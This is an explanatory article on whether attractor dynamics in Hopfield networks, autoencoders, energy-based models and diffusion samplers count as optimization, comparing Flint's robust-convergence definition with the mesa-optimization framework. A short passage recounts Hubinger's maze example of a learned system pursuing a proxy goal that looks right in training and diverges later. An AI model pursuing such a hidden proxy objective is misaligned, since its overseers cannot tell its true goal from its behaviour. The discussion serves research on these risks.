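# Learned attractor dynamics in Hopfield networks, energy-based models and diffusion samplers, and whether they count as optimization

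## The definition and the systems it is tested on

Hopfield networks, energy-based models and diffusion samplers are machine-learning systems that produce their output by changing an initial state, which may be mostly noise, step by step until it becomes a stored pattern or resembles the training data. John Hopfield described Hopfield networks in 1982 as a model of memory. Diffusion samplers are now a standard way to generate images.

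Whether this behaviour counts as optimization matters to AI safety researchers. One research group attributes the danger of powerful AI to its ability to optimize its environment strongly, and *Defining optimization* lists a formal definition of the term among the group's core research problems. A well-known informal definition requires only robust convergence. These systems appear to meet it, although few people would call an image denoiser an agent.

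Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input, on 500 small photographs until its copying error was almost zero. They then damaged a photograph with random noise or a coloured square, ran it through the network, and repeatedly fed the output back in as the next input. In many cases this restored the original photograph to within an error of 10⁻⁷. The recovery rate stayed well above chance even with half the image corrupted. Some damaged images instead turned into a similar photograph from the training set. The researchers also started the loop from 40,000 unfamiliar images and 20,000 samples of pure noise, and found no stable endpoints other than the 500 training photographs. The training objective measured only how well the network copied undamaged photographs, so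 its ability to restore damaged ones was a by-product.

### Four tests

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, published on the Alignment Forum in 2020, supplies the definition at issue. An optimizing system, in his sense, has four properties, and each gives a test:

1. There is a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction.
2. The target set, meaning the configurations where the system ends up, is small compared with the basin.
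3. Left alone, the system tends to move from the basin into the target set.
4. It keeps this tendency, towards the same target set, when something disturbs it on the way.

Flint asks whether the closed system as a whole has the tendency. He does not look for an optimizer separate from the thing it works on, and his definition does not refer to goals, beliefs or planning.

His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on the function (x² − 2)², which has a minimum at √2. The program starts with a guess of 1.0, computes the slope there, moves the guess a little way downhill, and repeats. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the guess halfway through, the program computes the slope at the new value and carries on towards √2. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after a change like that.

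The code Flint prints has a smaller basin than he claims, which is every number the computer can represent. The step size is 0.001, so each pass replaces x with x − 0.004x(x² − 2). Starts between 0 and about 15.9 reach √2, and their negatives reach −√2, whose square is also two. A start at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero. From about 15.9 to 22.4, the estimate jumps across zero and can end at either root. Beyond 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. So the program still reaches √2 if the guess is overwritten with 5, but it reaches −√2 if the guess is overwritten with −5 and diverges if it is overwritten with 30. The program still passes the four tests, but over a bounded basin, which is consistent with Flint's general view that every basin is finite.

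A ball in a valley meets the definition in the same way. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is nudged along the way. But it would stop rolling if its shape were changed to a cube, so it withstands only certain kinds of disturbance.

Balls bouncing around a billiard table also come to rest, yet Flint excludes them. Move one ball a few inches while the others are in motion and the final arrangement will probably be quite different, so there is no particular arrangement that the table recovers. (Much hangs on the choice of target here. If the target set were every arrangement in which the balls lie still, the table would pass.)

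A satellite does not meet the definition, because a push puts it into a slightly different orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Later in the essay, Flint cites a satellite as an example of a system that loops stably through its target set, which is inconsistent with this. The earlier verdict is right, since nothing draws neighbouring orbits together.

Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the bottle cap as a case that definitions of optimization can wrongly include. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not move water from a wide range of places into a narrow one. The target set and the basin are the same (water inside the bottle), and a molecule placed outside does not go back in.

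For Flint, systems can meet the definition to different degrees. Gravity alone will not get the ball past a barrier across the slope, but a robot with the goal of bringing the ball to the bottom can lift it over. He calls the ball alone a weak case of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one. He proposes three dimensions for describing such differences. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target without making it less robust. Altering a few memory cells would retarget the robot, but no comparable change would retarget the ball.

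Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. A tree cut at the trunk may sprout again and grow back towards its full size. He counts a network that identifies faces in a single forward pass as neither. He does not explain why, but the obvious reason is that the network takes in data and outputs a label, with no state that moves towards anything over time.

The autoencoder with its 500 photographs is also a feed-forward network. Run once, it belongs with the face recognizer. It becomes a candidate for optimization only when its output is repeatedly fed back in as input. In a companion experiment on 2,000 handwritten digits, Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that one pass could leave an unfamiliar digit looking almost unchanged, while repeated passes through the same weights turned it into one of the training digits. The definition therefore has to classify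 a network together with how it is run.

### States, attractors and energy

The mathematics behind the definition is much older than the essay. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules that determine how their values change over time. The values at one moment are the system's state, which is a point in the state space, the set of all possible states. For the photographs, a state is an image and the rule is "apply the network". An attractor is the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.

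The simplest attractor is a single point. Write f for the trained network. A fixed point x* is an image that the network returns unchanged, so f(x*) = x*. It is an attractor if every starting point in some small region around it converges to x* under repeated application of f. Its basin is the set of all starting points that converge to x*. Not every fixed point is an attractor. For example, the square-root program has a fixed point at 0, but it moves away from 0 when started at 0.001.

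Whether a fixed point is an attractor depends on whether small errors near it shrink or grow. Near √2, each pass of the square-root program multiplies a small error by about 0.984, so errors die out. Near 0 the multiplier is 1.008, so they grow. In a space of many dimensions the corresponding multipliers are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of the map's partial derivatives, and a fixed point is an attractor if all of them are below 1 in absolute value. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked this condition at each of the 500 photographs, and it held at every one. They find this remarkable because their rough intuition is that an arbitrary map in d dimensions would meet the condition with a chance of 1 in 2ᵈ, which is negligible for an image of thousands of pixels. The training procedure must therefore somehow make attractors more likely. They do not fully explain why it does, though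 they prove the result for networks trained on a single example.

An associative memory is a system that recovers a whole stored pattern from a damaged or partial one, and attractors are one way to build it. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) describes the mechanism: a cue sets the starting state, which lies in some basin, and the dynamics then converge to that basin's fixed point. In the photographs that came back wrong, the damage had moved the starting state into the basin of a different picture.

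An attractor can be a loop, called a limit cycle, instead of a point. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the cartoon *Steamboat Willie* into the next one, and the last into the first. When they applied the network repeatedly, starting from random noise, its output settled into the film's repeating sequence of frames. Similarly, a satellite would have to return to the same orbit after a push to pass Flint's tests.

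Many convergent systems also have an energy function, which assigns each state a number that the dynamics tend to lower. For the square-root program this function is (x² − 2)², and for the valley it is roughly height. Where an energy function exists, the attractors are at its local minima and the system converges by moving downhill. Khona and Fiete explain that theorists can write down the energy function from the connection strengths if the connection from unit i to unit j is always as strong as the one from j to i. Hopfield's networks have this symmetry. The designers of the photograph autoencoder did not construct an energy function, and retrieval consists only of applying the network repeatedly. Diffusion samplers use a related quantity, the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density and points towards more probable states.

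### Training and running

Two processes in these systems could be called optimization, and the question becomes trivial if one conflates them. During training, an algorithm such as gradient descent changes the network's weights, which set the strength of its connections, to reduce an error on the training data. During a run, the weights stay fixed and the state changes. Khona and Fiete make a similar distinction for the brain, treating connection strengths as fixed parameters over short timescales and as variables over longer ones.

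Few people dispute that training is optimization. It is an open question whether a trained network is itself optimizing when it turns a noisy image into a clean one, or is only the product of optimization that ended with training. The usual name for optimization by a trained system is learned optimization, or mesa-optimization.

The distinction also means that a mid-run perturbation changes the state, for example by adding fresh noise to a half-restored photograph, but leaves the weights alone. This is an easy test for the autoencoder because each pass depends only on the current image. A perturbed image is just another starting image, and it reaches the old target if it still lies in the old basin. Many diffusion samplers are more complicated because the network takes two inputs at each step, the image and the amount of noise it should contain by then, and a perturbation can make the second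 input wrong.

Iterated convergence also occurs outside networks that have memorized a few hundred pictures. According to *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), every autoencoder defines a vector field when its encoder and decoder run in a loop, and the resulting trajectories often settle into attractors. In the same paper, large vision models started from noise reached attractors that carry information about what the models had learned. Anyone who accepts Flint's definition should expect to find systems that may meet it in many networks, including ones not designed to run in a loop.

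### A definition that looks inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the word "mesa-optimization", gives the main rival definition. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Under this definition, being an optimizer depends on the algorithm the system implements and is "not a property of its input-output behavior".

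Under this definition, even robust convergence does not establish whether a system is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues exclude the bottle cap because it runs no search; the human who designed it did the searching. They also exclude ordinary image classifiers, which training has optimized but which generally do not optimize anything themselves. Flint excludes both as well, for different reasons. Flint does count a tree as an optimizing system, but Hubinger and colleagues would not, because they describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

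It is hard to say whether the square-root program counts as an optimizer. It moves through candidate answers and improves them, which is much the same reason Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers. But the loop uses only the slope of the objective, and it would run identically without the line of Flint's code that computes the objective itself. The classification therefore depends on whether a slope amounts to an explicitly represented objective. The same question matters for diffusion samplers, whose networks typically supply a direction at each step but no score for the image as a whole.

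It also matters who wrote the loop. The strongest chess and Go programs of 2019 combined a tree search written by engineers with heuristics learned by a network, and Hubinger and colleagues call the search hard-coded optimization. In the photograph experiment, too, people supplied the instruction to apply the network again, though the map it computes was learned in training.

In a 2021 episode of AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts, Evan Hubinger explained why he looks at a system's internals. He mentioned Flint's essay among the existing attempts at a definition and did not call the behavioural approach wrong, but he argued that behaviour during training leaves too much open. If every training maze has a green arrow at the exit, a system that heads for exits will act exactly like one that heads for green arrows until someone moves the arrow. He argued that estimating which of them training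 will produce requires knowing what an optimizer looks like from the inside. His own definition also has a weakness. The 2019 paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise account of what an optimizer is, so it would be hard to tell whether a given network contains one.

There are two ways to interpret the restored photograph. The robust-convergence definition may be too inclusive, since it covers almost anything with an attractor, and a network that converges to a nearby stored picture may have none of the features that make optimization a safety concern. Or the network may really optimize, in the same weak sense as the ball in the valley, and saying so sounds odd only because people expect an agent wherever there is optimization. Which interpretation is better depends partly on how wide the systems' basins are, which disturbances the systems survive, and what they converge to.

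## Hopfield networks and how they store patterns as attractors

Hopfield networks are the easiest systems to start with when studying basins of attraction and disturbances, because the proof that they converge takes only a few lines of algebra and a reader can work through a small network by hand.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, pointed out that any physical system with many stable states can serve as an associative memory. In his example, a good memory given only "& Wannier, (1941)" would retrieve the full reference for a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Making a chosen set of patterns stable is harder, and his network does that with a simple formula. Associative memories and recurrent networks both existed before 1982, but Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, credits Hopfield with combining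 them into one system whose convergence follows from an energy function.

### The 1982 model

The network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield wrote 0 and 1, but the algebra is cleaner with ±1.) The weight Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly unit j influences unit i, and no unit influences itself. The field on unit i is the weighted sum of the other units' values:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the current value of unit j. The network updates one unit at a time, in random order. The chosen unit becomes +1 if its field is positive, becomes −1 if its field is negative, and keeps its value if its field is zero.

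To store a set of patterns, write pᵢ for the value that pattern p gives to unit i, and set

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ pᵢpⱼ for i ≠ j

Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if it gives them the same value, and subtracts 1/N if it gives them opposite values. This is a Hebbian rule, named after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity changes the connections between neurons. The rule makes the weights symmetric, since pᵢpⱼ = pⱼpᵢ.

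### Why the energy never rises

The energy function is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

When unit i updates, only the energy terms that contain sᵢ can change. The terms with weights Jᵢⱼ and those with weights Jⱼᵢ have equal sums because the weights are symmetric, so with the factor of ½ they add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The field hᵢ does not depend on sᵢ, so the update does not change it. If sᵢ already has the sign of hᵢ, the unit stays as it is. If it has the opposite sign, the unit flips, −sᵢhᵢ goes from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|, and the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|.

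So no update raises the energy, and every flip lowers it. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left. Because it has only 2ᴺ states, it must eventually stop at a local minimum, where no single flip would lower the energy further. The proof does not guarantee that this is the lowest minimum or the intended memory. That limitation also mattered when Hopfield and David Tank applied such networks to optimization problems.

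Without symmetry, the energy terms containing sᵢ depend partly on how unit i influences the others, while the update depends only on how the others influence unit i. The convergence argument can then fail even with two units. If unit 1 copies unit 2 (J₁₂ = +1) and unit 2 takes the opposite value to unit 1 (J₂₁ = −1), a network starting from (+,+) never settles: unit 2 switches to −, unit 1 follows, unit 2 switches back to +, and unit 1 follows again, returning the network to (+,+).

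Symmetry is sufficient for convergence, but larger networks often converge without it. Hopfield ran networks of 30 units with random asymmetric weights, and most runs still ended in a stable state. With one set of weights, 50 runs reached only two or three end states in total. A few runs cycled between two states or wandered among states close to each other. Asymmetry matters when applying the model to brains because, as Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, a cortical neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all. A circuit with both kinds of neuron cannot have symmetric weights, and it may have no energy function.

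### Eight units and two patterns

Take N = 8 and store two patterns:

- A = (+,+,+,+,+,+,+,+)
- B = (+,+,+,+,−,−,−,−)

Two units in the same half match each other in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2/8 = 0.25. For two units in different halves, A adds 1/8 and B subtracts 1/8, so the weight is 0. The network is therefore two separate groups of four units.

In state A, every unit has a field of 0.75 and three neighbours that share its sign. Twelve pairs of units each contribute −0.25 to the energy, so E = −3.

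If one unit flips to −, three pairs contribute +0.25 instead of −0.25, so the energy rises to −1.5. The field on the flipped unit is still 0.75. The other three units in its half have fields of 0.25, also positive, so they keep their values if their turns come first. When the flipped unit's turn comes, it returns to + and the energy falls to −3.

If two units in the first half are flipped instead, making it (−,−,+,+), the energy is −1. Each − unit in that half has a field of +0.25 and each + unit has a field of −0.25, so any of the four would flip if updated first. If a − unit flips first, only one error remains and the network returns to A. If a + unit flips first, three units are now −, the fourth flips too, and the network ends at (−,−,−,−,+,+,+,+).

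That final state is B with every sign reversed. The energy contains only products of two units' values, so reversing every sign leaves it unchanged. A network that stores a pattern therefore also stores its mirror image, and this network's four attractors are A, B and their mirror images.

The state with two errors in one half lies on the edge between basins, but when each half has one error, the network corrects both in any update order. Whether a state belongs to a basin therefore depends on where its errors are as well as how many it has. Of the 256 possible states, 25 always reach A, whatever the update order, and another 25 always reach each of the other three attractors. The remaining 156 can reach more than one attractor, depending on the update order.

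This example also shows why the units update one at a time. If all eight units update at once from the state with two errors in one half, every unit in that half changes sign. The next step changes them back, so the network alternates between the two states forever and its energy stays at −1. Dehghani notes that symmetric weights do not prevent such two-step cycles when updates are simultaneous.

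### Why recall fails as patterns are added

Put a large network exactly in one of its stored patterns, a, and ask whether it stays there. Unit i stays put if its field has the same sign as aᵢ, which means that aᵢhᵢ is positive. Substituting the Hebbian weights gives

aᵢhᵢ ≈ 1 + (1/N) Σₚ Σⱼ aᵢpᵢpⱼaⱼ

where p runs over all the other patterns. The 1 is the signal from pattern a itself. The sum is interference from the other patterns, or crosstalk. In the eight-unit example, A contributes 7/8 to each field and B contributes −1/8, which is where the 0.75 comes from.

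If the K stored patterns are random, the crosstalk is a sum of about KN terms of size 1/N with random signs, so its mean is zero and its variance is about K/N. This ratio is called the load, α. A unit flips wrongly when the crosstalk is below −1, which is 1/√α standard deviations below its mean. The chance of this is about 0.08% per unit at a load of 0.1, 1.3% at 0.2 and 8% at 0.5.

Very large networks fail abruptly when the load exceeds about 0.138 patterns per unit, a limit that Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in the 1980s with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. The simple estimate suggests a gradual decline instead, with only 0.36% of units unstable at that load.

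What the simple estimate omits, as Dehghani explains, is feedback. It considers only a perfect copy of the pattern. Once crosstalk has flipped a few units, the state is no longer independent of the other patterns, and this adds to the noise on every other unit. In the full theory the noise variance is αr instead of α. At zero temperature, meaning with no randomness in how a unit responds to its field, the equations are

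m = erf(m/√(2αr)), r = 1/(1 − C)², C = √(2/(παr)) · exp(−m²/(2αr))

Here erf is the error function and C measures how strongly units respond to small changes in their fields. The overlap m is the average of aᵢsᵢ over all units. It is 1 for a perfect copy and about 0 for an unrelated state, and the share of wrong units is (1 − m)/2. A solution with m above zero exists only up to α ≈ 0.138. At this limit, r ≈ 1.5 and m ≈ 0.97, so a network just below it still recalls patterns with fewer than 2% of units wrong, but recall fails completely just above it.

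The 0.138 figure holds for random patterns stored with the Hebbian rule as the network grows without limit, and it allows a few wrong units. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, describe the original derivation as non-rigorous and report that later proofs confirmed it only for smaller loads. They also report that, for recall with no errors, a network of N units can hold up to N/(2 ln N) patterns if any given one is to be stable, and N/(4 ln N) if all of them are to be stable at once. With 1,000 units, that means about 72 and 36 patterns, against 138 when small errors are acceptable. Hopfield's own simulations with 100 units broadly agree. Recall was almost always exact with five patterns, but with fifteen, about half the patterns settled with fewer than five errors and the rest drifted to quite different states.

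Patterns in real data resemble each other, which makes them harder to store as separate attractors. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made two of them similar. Both were usually stable when they differed in 30 units, but they often fused into a single minimum when they differed in only 10. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, describe a remedy called the projection rule, which corrects the weights for correlations between patterns.

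### Shrinking basins and mixture states

Basins shrink well before the patterns become unstable. A damaged cue with overlap m provides a signal of only m, while the crosstalk stays the same. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units held 18 patterns, a load of 0.045. It recovered a pattern perfectly after he flipped 28% of the units, which left an overlap of 0.44. By the simple estimate, updating every unit once from that cue leaves about 2% of them wrong. At a load of 0.12, the same cue would leave about 10% wrong, and those errors would affect later updates.

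Recall in the classic network can even begin well and then fail. Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, attribute this to noise that grows as the overlap with the target grows. The energy proof does not exclude such failures, because the energy depends on the overlaps with all the patterns. Apart from a constant, it equals

E = −(N/2) Σₚ mₚ²

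where mₚ is the overlap with pattern p. The energy can fall while the overlap with the intended pattern falls too.

The same formula shows why the network has minima that nobody stored. Take three random patterns and give each unit the value that at least two of them share. This mixture agrees with each pattern on three-quarters of the units, so its overlap with each is ½. The field on a unit is then half the sum of the three patterns' values, which always has the sign of the majority, so the mixture is stable, at least when other patterns add little crosstalk. Its energy is about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern. Opposing crosstalk only has to exceed ½ to flip most of its units, compared with 1 for a stored pattern, so the mixture becomes unstable at a lower load. Yampolskaya and Mehta call mixtures of an odd number of patterns the most common unwanted attractors. Dehghani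 also describes a class of minima that resemble none of the stored patterns. Above the capacity limit the landscape still has many minima, but the memories can no longer be identified from them.

### Steeper energies

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity to the shape of the energy function. With a squared overlap, the energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a pattern, and many weak overlaps can outweigh one strong one. Their dense associative memory uses a steeper function F:

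E = −Σₚ F(Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ), with F(x) = xⁿ

Setting n = 2 gives the 1982 network again, apart from constants. When a network of 100 units is in the state of one stored pattern, the inner sum is 100 for that pattern and typically about 10 in magnitude for an unrelated one. The unrelated pattern therefore contributes about a hundredth as much energy as the stored pattern the network is in when n = 2, and about a ten-thousandth as much when n = 4.

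To update a unit, the network compares the energy with that unit at +1 and at −1 and keeps the lower value, so the energy again never rises. The signal-to-noise argument also carries over. At a stored pattern, flipping one unit raises that pattern's own energy term by about 2nNⁿ⁻¹. The noise from K random patterns has a standard deviation of 2n√(K(2n−3)!!Nⁿ⁻¹), where the double exclamation mark means the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. K can therefore grow as Nⁿ⁻¹ at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. For n = 2, Krotov and Hopfield recover the familiar 0.14N this way, but only by allowing a 0.5% error rate, a threshold they call arbitrary.

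If every unit must be recalled correctly, a network of N units can store at most about Nⁿ⁻¹/(2(2n−3)!! ln N) patterns. With 100 units, this is about 11 patterns for n = 2, 360 for n = 3 and 7,200 for n = 4. The patterns can outnumber the units even in a tiny network. Krotov and Hopfield stored the four lines of the truth table for "exclusive or" in three units, two for the inputs and one for the output. With n = 2, every state has the same energy, so the network cannot determine the output, but with n = 3 it produces the correct output for every input.

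Demircigil and colleagues took the idea to its limit with F(x) = eˣ. They proved that the network can then store about e^(αN) random patterns, where α is now a growth rate instead of a ratio, and still repair damage. The proof covers a random fraction ρ of wrong units, repaired with one update per unit, as long as

α < ½ I(1 − 2ρ), with I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

The theorem is about very large N, but putting N = 100 into the bound shows how quickly capacity falls as the required repair grows:

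| Share of units wrong in the cue | Upper bound on α | Patterns for N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.347 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 10% | 0.184 | about 100 million |
| 20% | 0.096 | about 15,000 |
| 30% | 0.041 | about 60 |

The theorem covers units flipped at random, not the worst units picked by an adversary, so a basin of this kind contains nearly all the states at a given distance but perhaps not every one. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) defines separate thresholds for a typical pattern and for all patterns, because with so many patterns, even a very small failure rate can mean losing many of them. Dehghani points out that if the network stores each pattern explicitly, the number of parameters grows with the number of patterns.

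### The log-sum-exp energy and attention

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to continuous values in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020). The state x and the stored patterns are now vectors of real numbers. In Dehghani's notation, apart from constants, the energy is

E(x) = ½|x|² − (1/β) log Σₚ exp(β p·x)

The first term keeps the state from growing without limit. The second, called a log-sum-exp, rewards similarity to stored patterns, and β sets how sharply the best match dominates. The update replaces the state with a weighted average of the patterns:

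x_new = Σₚ wₚ p, where wₚ = exp(β p·x) / Σ_q exp(β q·x)

The weights wₚ are positive and add up to 1, a construction known as softmax.

In the smallest example, the network stores the numbers +1 and −1, and the update is x_new = tanh(βx). If β is 1 or less, every starting value converges to 0, the average of the two patterns. If β is 2, a starting value of 0.1 goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and settles at about 0.96, close to the stored +1. Negative starting values settle near −1. β therefore determines whether the network recalls individual patterns or blends them. With more patterns, the update can also settle on the average of a subset.

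A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses attention to combine information from different positions in its input. Attention compares a query vector with a set of keys, turns the similarities into softmax weights, and outputs the weighted average of a set of values. If the stored patterns serve as both keys and values, and β is 1/√d for keys of dimension d, one step of attention is exactly one update of this Hopfield network.

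Dehghani stresses that this equivalence is narrow. Transformers normally compute keys and values separately, in which case the output need not lower this energy. They also pass their input through a finite stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until the state settles. A single attention step, like a single run of the photograph autoencoder, is not a candidate for optimization in Flint's sense.

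### Recent results on basin size

High capacity would be of little use if each pattern's basin shrank to almost nothing. Mimura and colleagues calculated basin sizes for dense associative memories with random patterns and simultaneous updates. For n = 3, their approximate formula for how the overlap changes in one step is

m_new = erf(m²/√(6K/N²))

The network recovers the pattern if the starting overlap is above a threshold, found by setting m_new = m. At a fifth of the maximum load, this threshold is 0.29, so recall succeeds with up to 36% of units wrong. The tolerance falls to 26% at half the maximum load, 18% at four-fifths, and about 8% just below the limit, at K ≈ 0.084N². Beyond the limit, recall fails altogether. Mimura and colleagues conclude that the tolerable share of errors stays well above zero even for large n, regardless of network size. They also find that for n of 3 or more,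 the noise no longer grows as recall proceeds, so runs that start well are less likely to fail later. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) also describes the basins of the exponential model as large.

Other designs come with guarantees about basins. *Oscillator-Based Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network of coupled oscillators that stores each memory as a stable pattern of phases, and proves that every memory has a minimum basin size that does not shrink as the network grows. Capacity still trades off against robustness. Building the network from cycles of eight oscillators instead of five roughly doubles the radius of the basins but reduces the number of memories. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) proves that if the stored patterns are far enough apart, each has its own fixed point, surrounded by a ball of starting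 states that all converge to it, and no two balls overlap.

Two results show that claims about basin size depend on the set-up. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) reports very large basins, but the noise affects only the visible units. The hidden units all start at zero and must reach their correct values before the visible units have changed much. In *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, Cowsik and Sriram (2026) stored patterns related by a family tree instead of independent ones. The basins reached about halfway to the neighbouring nodes of the tree, and some of those nodes were minima even though the network had never stored them.

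### The four tests

Hopfield's experiments with 30 units and five random patterns provide enough data to apply Flint's tests. (Five patterns in 30 units is above the 0.138 load limit, but that limit is sharp only for very large networks.) The five patterns and their mirror images make ten intended end states among about a billion possible states. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in one of the ten and another 5% ended very close to one. The remaining 10% reached stable states with no obvious meaning. The network therefore tends to move from a broad basin to a small target set.

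For the fourth test, flipping some units mid-run is equivalent to restarting from the changed state, as with the autoencoder. When Hopfield changed up to five of a stored pattern's 30 units, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. With twelve units changed, the rate fell to 20%, twice the chance rate. The network therefore passes the test for moderate disturbances. Larger ones often send it to a different memory, which is a failure only if the target is one particular pattern rather than the whole stored set.

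Hopfield networks also tolerate damage to their weights. When Hopfield replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, in a 100-unit network storing nine patterns, the error rate rose only to the level that twelve patterns would normally produce. When he kept only one direction of each connection, errors became more common but the network still had stable states. In Flint's terms this is extra robustness, because the network tolerates changes to the mechanism that makes it converge as well as changes to its state.

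Passing the four tests does not establish that a network remembers anything. When Hopfield stored 500 patterns in a network of 100 units, none of them was stable. The energy proof shows that a symmetric network this overloaded still settles into local minima when its units update one at a time. Any such minimum with a reasonably wide basin passes the tests as well as a stored pattern does. A memory differs from an unwanted minimum only in that someone meant to store it, and the robust-convergence definition does not include intent.

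### In what sense the weights are learned

The weights of the 1982 network depend on data, since storing different patterns produces different attractors. But the storage rule computes them in one step, without measuring or correcting errors. Hopfield assumed they came from "previous experience (or inheritance)", because synapses that strengthen with joint activity could build up the same weights gradually. Dehghani regards the rule as a way to embed given patterns, not a complete theory of learning.

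Hebbian storage is closer to training than this suggests, because storing a pattern is one step of gradient descent on that pattern's energy. For a fixed pattern p, the energy −½ ΣᵢΣⱼ Jᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ is also a function of the weights. The weight change that lowers it fastest is proportional to pᵢpⱼ, which is what the Hebbian rule adds. Unlike with the photograph autoencoder, the designer chose the attractors, and one step per pattern was enough.

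Later versions of the network are trained like other neural networks. Krotov and Hopfield started with 2,000 random memories and adjusted them by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, until the network could classify handwritten digits. With n = 3, its error rate was below 1.6%. However, the network held the image fixed and updated the ten digit-label units only once, so its state did not converge over repeated updates.

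In Lipshutz's *Low-dimensional representations & associative memory energy functions*, the network's state descends an energy function while slower Hebbian learning from noisy inputs shapes that function. The network can learn attractors that form a line or a ring. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) finds that, as a network's weights change, the basins that form differ in size and have complicated boundaries.

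The one-shot rule also leaves the mixture states as minima, which is a practical weakness compared with longer training. It lowers the energy of each chosen pattern but includes no step to detect other states that have become minima.

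## Energy-based models and descent on a learned landscape

Training an energy-based model takes longer than Hebbian storage, and it also finds low-energy states that do not resemble the data and raises their energy.

In such a model, a neural network takes an input x, such as an image, and outputs one number, the energy E(x). Researchers mostly use these models to generate images, though some use them to solve reasoning problems. The energy defines a probability density:

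p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. If one image has an energy 1 lower than another, it is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. Nobody can compute Z for images, because the integral covers thousands of dimensions, so nobody can directly calculate how probable the training data are. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains that samples from the model are enough to estimate the gradient that training needs.

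### The training gradient

Training adjusts the weights θ to make the data as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z over the data. The derivative of the first term is the average of ∂E/∂θ over the data. For the second term,

∂(log Z)/∂θ = (1/Z) ∫ −(∂E/∂θ) exp(−E(x)) dx = −⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over the model's samples

because exp(−E(x))/Z is the model's own density. The full gradient is therefore

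⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over the data − ⟨∂E/∂θ⟩ over the model's samples

Gradient descent changes the weights in the opposite direction, so the energy falls at data points and rises at the model's samples. If the landscape has a deep valley where there are no data, samples collect there and the next updates fill it in. The updates stop when the two averages are equal.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight k and energy E(x) = kx²/2, and the data have mean 0 and variance 1. Since ∂E/∂k = x²/2, the gradient is half the difference between the variance of the data and the variance of the samples. If the samples are too spread out, k increases and the energy curve becomes steeper. The model's density is a bell curve with variance 1/k, so training stops at k = 1.

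### Langevin sampling

The usual way to draw samples is Langevin sampling, which starts from some x and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to x, keeping the weights fixed.
2. Move x downhill by η times the gradient, where η is a small step size.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation √(2ηT) to every coordinate.

In one line, with ξ for standard Gaussian noise, this is

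x_new = x − η∇E(x) + √(2ηT) ξ

T is the temperature, which is 1 for the density p(x) above. One run of the sampler is called a chain.

The energy E(x) = x²/2 has gradient x. With η = 0.1, T = 1 and a starting value of 5, the first gradient step moves x to 4.5, and the noise then shifts it by about 0.45 in either direction. Averaged over many chains, x is 0.61 after 20 steps and 0.03 after 50. Without noise, a single chain would follow this average path and settle at 0, but the noise keeps every chain moving. The variance across chains follows v_new = 0.81v + 0.2 and levels off at about 1.05. This final variance approaches T as the step size shrinks toward 0.

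### Convergence to a point and to a distribution

At zero temperature, the state in this example converges to a point. At any higher temperature, only the distribution over many chains converges. Montanari and colleagues point out that the noise sometimes raises the energy and lets the state escape from local minima. They also give conditions under which the dynamics have exactly one stationary distribution, with density proportional to exp(−E(x)/T). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current distribution and the stationary one never increases, but it is not defined for a single state.

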